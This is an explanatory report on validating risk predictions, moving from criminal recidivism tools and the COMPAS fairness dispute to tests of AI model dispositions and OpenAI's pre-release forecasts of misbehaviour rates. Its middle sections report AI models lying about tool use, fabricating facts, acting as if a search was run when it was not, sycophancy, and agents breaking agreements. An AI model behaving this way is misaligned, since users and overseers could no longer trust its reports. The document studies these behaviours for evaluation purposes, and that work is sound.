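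The same inspectorate found that the Dutch probation services had been running OxRec incorrectly since 2018. Their software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners and used a wrong value for drug problems. In a simulation, these and other faults put about 21% of predictions of general reoffending in the wrong risk category, usually one that was too low. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that the services used the tool about 44,000 times a year. It also quotes Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, as saying that the errors arose in the local software and changed the predicted risk by only about 1% on average.

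Both estimates could be right. The inspectorate's simulation covered every possible combination of answers, including some that may be rare among real offenders, and larger errors in opposite directions can average out to a small one. Either way, the developers' validation study could not establish the accuracy of software that calculated something different. The probation services could have looked for such errors by regularly comparing their own predictions with later convictions.

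### What the reviews found

*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies of commonly used tools, covering 597,665 people. Its main results come from 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and did not involve the tool's developers. The AUCs ranged from .57 to .75. For the tool with the most studies, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, they ranged from .58 to .69.

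Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, and both examined the Static-99 or its revision, the Static-99R. In one, the E/O was 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.07), so the tool predicted almost twice as many sexual reoffenders as the records contained. In the other, it was 1.30, but the interval (0.87 to 1.96) was too wide to tell whether the tool overpredicted. For every other tool in the review, a judge could not tell from the 36 studies whether a stated risk of 30% was correct.

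The situation in forensic psychiatry is similar. Ogonah and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, which covered 36 tools and 10,460 patients in 12 countries. For violent reoffending, the pooled AUCs ranged from .64 for the Static-99 to .72 for the H10, a set of ten questions about a patient's history. AUCs in individual studies ranged from .39, which is worse than chance, to .86. Nineteen of the 50 studies had fewer than 100 participants. Only one study reported calibration, and 41 reported no measure of accuracy other than the AUC.

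These gaps matter because tools with similar AUCs can lead to very different decisions. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (Sivak, Forsman and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of FoVOx, a tool that estimates the risk that a discharged patient will commit a violent crime. In a test on 767 Swedish patients, the AUCs were .69 at one year and .71 at two. The calibration slopes were 0.83 and 0.95, and the Brier scores were .061 and .101.

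They also reported what would happen if a hospital treated everyone above a certain predicted risk as dangerous. With a threshold of 20%, the tool would identify only 2% of the patients who went on to commit a violent crime within a year. With a threshold of 5%, it would identify 70% of them, but it would also flag 43% of the patients who did not. A hospital could not have worked out either result from the AUC of .69. (Fazel, who helped develop FoVOx as well as OxRec, is an author of this study and of both reviews.)

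Some tools give only a label such as "high risk" instead of a probability, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the Dutch probation system, "high" means at least a 19.6% risk of sexual reoffending on the Static-99R, but at least a 50% risk of general reoffending on OxRec. Inspectie JenV notes that probation staff see only the label for the Static-99R, and that nobody has checked the tool's calibration in the Netherlands. A Dutch study found that the Static-99R ranks offenders reasonably well, with an AUC of .74, but it may still be wrong to call a man in the Netherlands with a score of 6 high risk.

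### A Static-99R study with up to 20 years of follow-up

Baudin and colleagues studied 146 men whom Swedish courts had convicted of sexual offences in the 1990s and sent for psychiatric investigation. Three of the researchers scored the men from old files without knowing who had reoffended. The team could follow 100 of the men for at least five years after release, and 11 received a new conviction for a sexual offence in that time.

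The AUC at five years was .79, with a 95% confidence interval of .70 to .87. It was .73 at ten years and .74 at both fifteen and twenty. The ranking seems to have stayed fairly accurate over time, although the twenty-year analysis included only 36 men and had a confidence interval of .58 to .88.

Within five years, 8 of the 31 men with scores of 6 or more had been reconvicted of a sexual offence, compared with 3 of the 69 men with lower scores. A high score therefore identified most of the men who were reconvicted, but most high scorers were not. None of the 41 men with scores below 4 had been reconvicted, so the scale was better at identifying men who would not be reconvicted than men who would.

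The researchers checked calibration by comparing these results with two sets of published norms. The routine norms predicted about 16 reoffenders, for an E/O of 1.43. The norms for high-risk offenders predicted about 20, for an E/O of 1.83. The scores and the AUC were the same in both cases, but the expected number of reoffenders depended on which norms the evaluator used. The high-risk norms fitted the data worse, although they might have seemed the natural choice for men with mental disorders.

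Even the routine norms had a Brier score of .092, only slightly better than the .098 from predicting 11% for every man regardless of his score. The scale looks much better when judged by its AUC, partly because reoffending was rare, which left little room for the Brier score to improve.

The study had only 11 reoffenders, too few to establish how well calibrated the routine norms are. Fazel and colleagues cite guidelines that recommend at least 100 outcomes in a validation study. The confidence interval for the norms' E/O ran from 0.87 to 2.35, so the norms may have slightly underpredicted reoffending or predicted more than twice the true rate. The men the researchers couldn't follow for five years were more likely to have psychotic disorders, so the results may not apply to the most severely ill.

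### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial risk tool that gives American defendants scores from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high risk much more often than white defendants, so its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants.

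The developer, Northpointe, replied that similar shares of the Black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend, so the rating meant about the same for both groups. This is a form of equal calibration, applied to labels instead of probabilities.

Both claims can be true. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) gives the following counts from ProPublica's data.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
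|---|---|---|
| All | 3,695 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Rated high risk | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |

Suppose, for simplicity, that exactly 60% of the people rated high risk in each group reoffended. The other 40%, about 870 Black defendants and 342 white defendants, would be false positives. The tool would then have rated 48% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk (870 of 1,794), compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend (342 of 1,488).

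A short derivation shows why this conflict is hard to avoid. Let p be a group's base rate, s the share of its reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk, and v the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. In a group of N people, the tool correctly rates spN people high risk. For each of them, it wrongly rates (1 − v)/v others high risk. Dividing these false positives by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

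false positive rate = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p).

If two groups have the same s and v but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the tool makes no false positives. In ProPublica's data, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so a tool with equal s and v would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) credits the proofs of this result to two 2016 papers, one by Kleinberg and colleagues and one by Chouldechova.

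The proofs allow some combinations of calibration and equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a way to adjust the Broward County scores so that the probabilities are calibrated in each group and the high and low ratings have equal error rates. But by the formula above, a high rating must then mean a different chance of reoffending for Black defendants than for white defendants. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) reports that when errors in the predicted probabilities themselves were equalized, the probabilities were no longer calibrated.

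ProPublica's data also contained a processing error that raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% (Barenstein, 2019, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*). Correcting it changes the share of people rated high risk who reoffend but has little effect on the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The same error makes the base rates in the table above too high.

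ProPublica correctly reported that the tool's mistakes fell more heavily on Black defendants, although its ratings had similar predictive value for both groups, as Northpointe said. The proofs can't show which kind of equality courts should want. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against measuring fairness by equal false positive rates, and notes that base rates differ far more between men and women than between racial groups.

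Both sides also relied on criminal records. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the difference in base rates. A tool perfectly calibrated to those records would overstate the risk that Black defendants will offend, relative to white defendants. Comparing the scores with the same records would not reveal this error.

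### What a ranking of AI models can support

A developer that reports only how its AI models rank on a test of misconduct gives the same kind of information as an AUC. Suppose the company with the negotiating agents tests five models, and its later records confirm the ranking exactly. The company then has good reason to prefer the best-ranked model to the other four. But the ranking would be the same whether that model broke one agreement in 10,000 or one in 20, so the company couldn't use the ranking to decide whether the model is safe enough to deploy or how many contracts to inspect.

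For those decisions, the company would need the test to give a predicted rate, such as "this model will break 2% of its agreements", and would have to compare it with the actual rate. To observe 100 broken agreements at a true rate of one in 1,000, it would need records of about 100,000 agreements. Agents that make thousands of agreements a day could generate those records much faster than researchers can collect reconviction data on released prisoners. The company would still need its random checks to find hidden breaches.

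If the predicted rates turned out to be consistently twice the real ones, the company could halve them, but no such adjustment would fix a test that ranked the models badly.

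## What tests of AI dispositions have predicted so far

Researchers have given AI models many disposition tests, but have rarely checked the scores against how the models behaved with real users. Most validation studies compare a model's questionnaire answers with its behavior on a separate task the researchers designed. A few use cooperation games, and one compares the game results with the work of simulated agent teams. The evidence closest to real use comes from OpenAI, which forecast how often a new model would misbehave and then measured how often it did.

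### Questionnaires and separate tasks

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 language models three questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and paired each with a task a user might set. For the sexism questionnaire, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that reflect gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods to users who differed only in race, and the researchers checked whether white users got better-off areas. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas, and the researchers used another model to identify which values the advice supported.

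The questionnaires predicted little. Across the 16 models that followed the task instructions well enough, the rank correlations between questionnaire and task results were either weakly positive or negative. They were negative for sexism and racism, so the models with the most biased task output tended to give the least biased questionnaire answers. With 16 models, only a correlation beyond about .50 in either direction is clearly distinguishable from chance, so the weaker negative results may be due to chance. But if the questionnaires had predicted behavior well, the study would probably have detected it.

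The models' scores on the racism and sexism questionnaires did correlate with each other, at .47, roughly as they do in people. A developer who looked only at such correlations would have had some evidence of the tests' construct validity, even though the tests failed to predict behavior.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found a similar gap in eight open models. They used 104 real questions from chatbot users and people seeking personal advice, and gave each question five possible replies. Earlier research with 681 people had established which values and personality traits the replies expressed. The team ranked ten values and five traits within each model by calculating how likely the model was to produce each reply, then compared these rankings with those from questionnaires.

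Two questionnaires on the same subject produced similar rankings, with average correlations of .74 for values and .77 for traits. Questionnaire results correlated much less with the probabilities of prewritten replies, at .28 to .31 for values and .11 to .26 for traits. One likely reason is that it is obvious what the questionnaire items measure. The models answered less consistently when the items were disguised. The reply probabilities are also only a rough guide to what a model would write itself.

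A model's behavior also doesn't seem to change along with its answers about itself. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models personality questionnaires and tasks such as a card-gambling game, under varying prompts and settings. About 24% of the relationships between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but barely affected how often it gave in to a user's opinion. The larger models did somewhat better, so newer ones may too.

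*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), by Taubenfeld and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, tests models on the advice they give instead of how they describe themselves. The team turned 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into STAR, a set of 2,262 situational judgment items in which a user asks for advice, and tried it on 25 models. In one item, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human raters preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking at once.

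The team tested whether self-reports predicted advice using only scenarios on which people disagreed, since a model might recommend an obviously right action whatever its general tendency. The self-reports were poor predictors. Within each trait, they often failed to show which models would give more advice of that kind. Every model also rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This is weaker evidence, because the share of impulsive advice depends on how attractive the scenarios make the impulsive option.

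Even when people were evenly split, ten models from different families agreed with each other at least 83% of the time on average. Like range restriction, this similarity leaves few differences for a questionnaire to predict.

A situational judgment item is itself a test. Grok 4's answer shows what it recommends, but not what it would do with the user's credit card and permission to book. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore showed that one kind of test doesn't predict another, and STAR still needs to be validated against how models behave in use.

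*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering matters such as honesty, manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. Many of the scenarios had several turns and simulated tools. Models that did well on one kind of behavior tended to do well on others, which suggests a general factor. But one AI judge scored every scenario, so a quirk of that judge could have contributed to the pattern. The study also has no outside criterion, so it doesn't show whether the scores predict anything else.

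### Cooperation games and the work of agent teams

Economists study cooperation with games in which each player can gain at the group's expense. These games suit the company with the negotiating agents because the agents have to act rather than describe themselves. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested whether play in such games predicts how well agents work together.

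The researchers had 41 open models play six games, usually with ten copies of the same model in two groups of five. They then used the same models to run teams of agents. Each team analyzed invented scientific data and wrote a report, drawing on a shared budget for its work. Across 17,388 runs, an AI judge scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows the estimated change in each score when a measure of a model's behavior in one game rises by one standard deviation, holding constant its behavior in the other games and several measures of ability.

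| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | .019 | -.039 | -.096 |
| Contributing more to prevent a shared loss | .002 | .013 | -.023 |
| Giving more to one's own group | -.052 | .151 | -.268 |
| Taking more from a common pool | -.065 | .651 | .043 |
| Taking more from a common pool when players can punish each other | .020 | -.520 | .311 |
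| Withdrawing more from a pool to do one's share of a joint project | -.023 | -.162 | -.232 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative play predicts better teamwork, but the table gives only mixed support. Models that gave more to their group produced less accurate and less complete reports. Taking more from a common pool was associated with much higher quality in one version of the game and much lower quality in the other. A change of .651 is implausibly large on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking in the two versions may be so closely related that the regression can't separate their effects, which often produces large estimates with opposite signs.

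The joint-project game is the only one with the same sign for all three outcomes. The researchers interpret its result as a benefit of conserving resources, but under the game's rules, withdrawing more can also help the group. Each agent loses one point for every unit it withdraws, and everyone receives 20 points if both groups produce enough. If all ten agents withdraw 6 units each, the project succeeds and each gains 14 points, but if they withdraw 5 each, it fails. Up to 6 units, an agent that withdraws more is therefore giving up its own points to help the group, and withdrawals are wasteful only beyond that. The average withdrawal doesn't show whether the models that did worse were contributing to the group or wasting resources.

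The study also includes thousands of runs but only one score per model for each game, so its evidence on how game play relates to teamwork comes from just 41 models. The regression has no term for other differences between models, so its confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The evidence justifies trying games as a cheap first screen, but not relying on them to choose agents.

A game score can also be hard to interpret. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) notes that when every player is a copy of one model, a fixed habit of contributing can look the same as a careful response to the stakes. The difference would matter to the company, because an agent with a fixed habit might keep cooperating when incentives changed. To tell the two apart, the study varies the risk and pairs models with partners whose behavior is fixed.

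Results also differ between studies. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less in a public goods game, while Kumar and colleagues found no such difference on average across their six games. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), general ability correlated at only .16 with performance on a task where models lost nothing by helping. But the study tested only eight models, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about -.6 to .8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction.

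None of these studies followed models into deployment, and there appears to be no published study relating a model's play in cooperation games to its conduct with real users. Even the agent teams worked on invented data in a setting the researchers controlled.

### Forecasting misbehavior from real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) sampled models' conduct directly, in situations that users had already created, instead of measuring a trait and inferring conduct from it. The method has five steps.

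1. The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removes identifying information, and cuts each conversation off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior in these replies. A separate AI grader labels the known kinds, such as lying about the use of tools.
4. The share of replies with each kind of misbehavior becomes the forecast. The team freezes the forecasts and the grading instructions.
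5. After release, the same graders label the new model's replies to real users, and the team compares the results with the forecasts.

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The team registered its first forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. The team also made forecasts for two earlier models, but only in retrospect.

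The simplest prediction is whether each kind of misbehavior will become more or less common with a new model. The researchers compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had previously made models misbehave. The comparison covers only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and only cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the existing test in 7 of 13 (54%).

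The comparison covers only thirteen cases, and the three on extremism account for much of the gap between the simulation and the existing test. The existing test recorded no extremist content from any of the models, so it could not predict a change, and this counted as an error each time. Without those cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the existing test in 7 of 10. The three errors are still real failures, because the rate of extremist content in use did change and the existing test was too insensitive to show it.

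The forecasts of actual rates varied widely in accuracy. The following are incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

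The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted that the rate would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's record. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 redo its own replies in real conversations. The simulated rates of some behaviors were still far from the real ones, so the main problem was that the simulation ran the model and its tools differently from the live product. OpenAI estimated that fixing this would have cut the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all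 the forecasts.

A developer could also forecast without a simulation, by assuming that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this method for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was slightly worse, and the planned statistical test gave no evidence of an advantage (p = .66).

The simulation did better than repeating the old rate in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Forecasts are most useful when changes are large, but repeating the old rate works badly in those cases by definition, and a developer can't identify them until after release.

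### Why .91 is not a validity coefficient

OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for each of three models. Across these 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats equal ratios as equal distances. A correlation of .40 would be impressive in hiring, but the two figures measure different things, so the higher one doesn't show that OpenAI can predict models far better than psychologists can predict people.

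A validity coefficient for an integrity test measures whether people who score worse later behave worse. In OpenAI's analysis, most of the variation is between kinds of misbehavior, not between models, so predictions could correlate strongly with outcomes without identifying which models behave worse. Similarly, a consultant could predict for three firms that lateness will be common, theft less common and arson very rare. Those predictions would correlate strongly with the firms' records even if the consultant didn't know which firm had the most theft.

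On a logarithmic scale, the simulation's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 correlate at about .88 with the model's actual published rates. Repeating GPT-5.2's rates gives a correlation of about .87, so someone who knew nothing about the new model could have done nearly as well by this measure.

Predicting how much each rate would change between the two models is a more demanding test, and the simulation's predicted changes correlate with the actual ones at only about .39. Leaving out one bad forecast, for calculator hacking, raises the correlation to about .73. Both sets of changes are also measured from the same GPT-5.2 rates, so any error in those rates inflates the correlation. The simulation seems to predict change to some extent, but 20 cases are too few to say how well.

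To get a figure comparable with the validity coefficient of a test for people, researchers would need forecasts and real outcomes for one kind of misbehavior across many models. The company with several hundred negotiating agents could get one by replaying openings from past negotiations with every agent, recording how often each one tried to break an agreement, and correlating those rates with broken agreements over the next three months.

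If the company used an AI grader for both measurements, it would have to check the grader against human judgments. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, which makes the two rates comparable. But if the graders miss a kind of deception both times, the forecast will still look accurate.

OpenAI's method simulates only one reply. This would be a bigger problem for the company than in ordinary chat, because an agent may break an agreement weeks after making it, in response to things the supplier has done since. For agents that use tools, the simulation must also generate what each tool would return. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI staff. Another model could barely tell the simulator's results from real ones when the simulator had extra information, such as the original code. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on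 its own past work, the rates of misbehavior were close to the real rates. They also made forecasts for its successor, GPT-5.5, but the paper doesn't compare these with GPT-5.5's actual behavior.

OpenAI also says its method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a breach is that rare but very harmful, the company would still need tests designed to provoke it, though such tests can't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

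## How far the situation limits what a trait can predict

Unlike OpenAI's simulation, most disposition tests measure conduct or attitudes in one setting to forecast conduct in others. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that people's traits are a poor basis for such forecasts. His argument started the person-situation debate, which lasted decades and clarified when a trait measure can be expected to work.

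### Mischel's argument

The argument that many psychologists took from Mischel's book *Personality and Assessment* has three premises.

1. People's conduct varies so much between situations that one act is a poor guide to the next.
2. Scores on trait questionnaires rarely correlate above about .30 with conduct that researchers measure in some other way.
3. A correlation of .30 is small, so situations must matter more than traits.

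If all three are true, broad traits such as honesty explain little of what people do.

The classic evidence for the first premise is a 1928 study of schoolchildren by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May. According to Macmillan's *The Social–Cognitive Approach*, knowing whether a child would cheat on a test barely helped predict whether the child would steal money.

The second premise rests on the correlations of .20 to .30 that Mischel kept finding, which he called the "personality coefficient". *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) notes that another critic later raised the limit to .40. The premise has held up fairly well. The revised estimate of the correlation between integrity tests and job performance is .31, close to Mischel's limit.

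Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* points out that the most talkative person at the party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue. A validity coefficient requires only this relative consistency. But Mischel and Shoda's *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995) reports that people's relative standing in one situation typically has a low correlation with their standing in another. Both sides of the debate accept that this correlation is typically low but above zero.

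### Adding up many acts

In 1979 Seymour Epstein replied that psychologists should predict people's average conduct instead of single acts. Chance matters less over many acts, just as it matters less over a baseball player's whole season than in a single game. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much reliability improves as more acts are averaged.

Suppose that any two acts by the same person correlate at r. Each act then has a stable part, which accounts for a share r of its variance, and an accidental part, which accounts for the rest. In a total of k acts, the stable part is the same every time, so its variance grows to k²r. The accidental parts partly cancel, so their variance grows only to k(1 − r). Dividing the stable part's variance by the total variance gives the reliability:

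reliability = k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If single acts correlate with each other at .20, the total of 20 acts has a reliability of 4 / 4.8 = .83. The last column of this table shows the results for a test that correlates at .30 with the stable tendency.

| Number of acts | Reliability of the total | Test's correlation with the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .13 |
| 5 | .56 | .22 |
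| 20 | .83 | .27 |
| 100 | .96 | .29 |

The same test appears almost useless for predicting a single act but respectable for predicting the total of 20 acts. Adding up acts doesn't improve the test itself, though, and its correlation with the total can never exceed .30. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides of that debate were right, because traits predict momentary behavior weakly and long-run trends well.

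This makes a single rare act a poor criterion. Suppose half of the company's negotiating agents break one agreement in 1,000 and the other half break three in 1,000. Although the second group breaks agreements three times as often, the outcomes of two agreements by the same agent correlate at only about .0005. (This is the variance of the agents' rates, .001², divided by the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, .002 × .998.) A record of 20 agreements would have a reliability of .01. To reach .83, the company would need about 10,000 agreements from each agent.

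A busy agent might supply that many. But if the company fears a single ruinous breach, after which it would shut the agent down, there would be no repeated breaches to add up. The company could count minor breaches instead, but it would first have to show that agents prone to minor breaches are also prone to ruinous ones. Hartshorne and May's results are a reason not to assume this.

### Comparing traits with situations

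Mischel's third premise is the weakest. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on the power of situations into correlations, which W. W. Norton lists. The number of bystanders correlated at -.38 with whether people helped someone in need, and being in a hurry at -.39. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority, the victim's isolation correlated at .42 with obedience, and the closeness of the authority figure at .36. These effects were unusually large. A later review found that the typical effect of a situation in social psychology experiments was .21.

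So if a correlation of .30 or .40 is too small to matter, most of the evidence for the power of situations is too weak as well. The comparison is rough, because the size of a situational effect depends on how different the experimenter makes the conditions. But it shows that when a trait explains 9% of the variance in conduct, the situation need not explain the other 91%. The remainder also includes measurement error, chance and the person's other traits.

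### Patterns that averages hide

Mischel later wrote that researchers had been "looking in the wrong places" for personality. They had expected it to appear as a stable ranking of people across situations. He and Yuichi Shoda proposed that it also appears in stable if-then patterns. For example, a child might consistently be aggressive if an adult gives a warning but friendly if another child approaches.

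The researchers tested this at a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded how the child responded to five situations: teasing by another child, a friendly approach by another child, and praise, a warning or a punishment from an adult. The researchers compared each child with the average child in the same situation, which removed the effect of situations that provoke everyone. They then checked whether the child's remaining variation across situations was similar in two separate sets of observations.

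The average correlation between the two sets was .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk. It would have been zero if the variation had been noise. One child was much more verbally aggressive than others after an adult's warning, but less so than average when a peer approached in a friendly way. A second child was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way.

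Two of the company's agents could likewise break the same number of agreements, one when a supplier is rude and the other when a cheaper offer arrives. A single cooperation score would not distinguish them, even though the company could safely give the second agent contracts that no rival can bid on.

Funder accepts that if-then patterns exist but doubts that they add much. In a study he cites, people's overall levels of behavior had a stability of about .80, compared with about .30 for their if-then patterns. The patterns are harder to measure because they are what remains after subtracting each person's average. He also warns that narrower traits predict better but explain less. For example, we learn almost nothing by concluding that someone who dominates business meetings has a tendency to dominate business meetings.

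This objection matters less to a company that only wants accurate forecasts. It can also put an agent through the same situation thousands of times, which nobody could do with the children at the camp. The company should still start with the overall rate of broken agreements and add patterns only if they repeat in new data.

### Strong and weak situations

In some situations, people act much the same whatever their traits. Dalal, Meyer and colleagues (2012) give the example of traffic lights in *Dissecting Situational Strength*. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, which makes it a strong situation. A yellow light is a weaker one, in which cautious drivers stop and daring ones speed up, so a test of caution would predict what drivers do at yellow lights better than at red ones.

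Dalal and colleagues describe four features that make a situation at work strong. For the company's agents, they might look like this:

- Clarity: the instructions state exactly when an agent may cancel an agreement.
- Consistency: no other instruction, such as "always get the lowest price", conflicts with them.
- Constraints: the software blocks any cancellation that a manager hasn't approved.
- Consequences: breaking an agreement has serious costs.

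A related idea, trait activation, concerns whether a situation gives a trait a chance to show. *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited* (Judge and Zapata, 2015) explains that a trait should predict performance better where the work contains cues relevant to that trait. An agent that keeps an agreement when it has no better offer shows little about its reliability. The company's test therefore needs items in which breaking the agreement would benefit the agent.

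Meta-analyses mostly support both ideas. In *A meta-analytic investigation into the moderating effects of situational strength*, Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio (2009) examined how well conscientiousness predicts job performance in different occupations. Dalal and colleagues report that the observed correlation ranged from .09 in occupations with very strong situations, such as subway operator, to .24 in those with very weak ones, such as curator or poet. Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio (2012) later corrected the analysis in *Erratum*, so the exact figures may have changed.

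Judge and Zapata found that all of the Big Five personality traits predicted performance better in jobs with loosely structured work and more freedom to make decisions. They also found effects specific to certain traits. For instance, extraversion predicted performance better in jobs that require social skills.

Limits on what people can do may weaken a trait's ability to predict behavior more than high stakes do. In *Situational Strength as a Moderator*, Bowling, Khazon and colleagues pooled 101 samples with 19,494 people to study the link between job satisfaction and performance. The link was weaker in jobs with more constraints, but not in jobs where actions had more serious consequences. Job satisfaction is an attitude, not a trait, so this is only indirect evidence about disposition tests.

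These studies compare occupations, which differ in much more than situation strength. For example, performance may be harder to measure in some of them. The effect is also limited, since even a correlation of .24 is within the range Mischel complained about.

### What happens when a model's answers leave the conversation

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues tested whether similar limits apply to language models. Members of the team had earlier found that broad personality questionnaires barely predicted what models did. This time they also asked models about specific behavior, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, whereas a Big Five item might only cover whether a model is cautious in general.

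The study tested 11 models on four tasks. The card game measured risk-taking. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, read a conflicting opinion and answered again. The honesty task measured how confident a model was in its factual answers and whether its confidence changed when it reviewed them. The last task measured implicit bias through word associations.

The behavior-specific questions were about one of two policies, such as judging independently or deferring when uncertain. The researchers scored how closely the model's behavior then matched that policy. They ran each model under 27 combinations of system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), random seed and temperature (which controls how random the output is). With two policies, this gave about 54 runs per model and task.

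The researchers calculated correlations across these runs within each model, then averaged them over models. The averages therefore show whether a model acts more in line with a policy in the runs where it endorses that policy more strongly. They aren't comparable with validity coefficients from hiring, because they don't measure whether models that endorse a policy more strongly behave better than other models.

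When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the behavior-specific questions had an average correlation of .40 with behavior on the three tasks other than implicit bias. The best Big Five correlations on those tasks were only .06 to .07. The behavior-specific questions had a large built-in advantage because they named the same policy the researchers used to score the behavior. Funder warned about this near-circularity, though it would not matter to a developer if the forecasts were accurate in use.

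The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The table shows the correlations for the set of behavior-specific questions that predicted best in each task.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | -.07 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | -.59 | -.66 |

The models' answers to the sycophancy questions were fairly similar in the two conditions, with a correlation of .59, but the correlation for their behavior was -.02. The questionnaire had changed the behavior it was supposed to predict. When questions about judging independently were still in the conversation, the models almost never gave in, and 99.7% of their sycophancy scores were at the minimum. In fresh conversations, several of the same models gave in at least three quarters of the time.

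The average correlation of .53 for honesty is less reassuring than it looks, because three models had correlations of .86 or more in separate conversations while seven had .15 or less. With all four tasks combined, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link. Giving the models fictional characters to play generally made their answers more consistent between conversations, but didn't restore the link in any model that had lost it.

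A developer choosing between models would need correlations across models, and 11 models are too few to estimate them well. Models with higher average neuroticism scores did take fewer risks in the card game, but the relationship between openness and implicit bias was strong and opposite to what the researchers expected. The models are also older than today's leading ones, and the tasks didn't involve long conversations or tool use.

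### System prompts and scaffolds as strong situations

A company can make an agent's situation strong through its system prompt and its scaffold, the software that gives the agent tools and limits its actions. If agents respond as people do, a disposition test should predict less about agents that work under detailed rules and approval checks than about agents with more freedom. This inference comes from research on people, and none of the studies described here tested it.

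The sycophancy result gives some support to the idea that text in a conversation can act as a strong situation, reducing the differences between models. A few questions about independent judgment removed nearly all of those differences. But questions about the other policy, deferring when uncertain, left large differences, so text in the conversation doesn't always have this effect.

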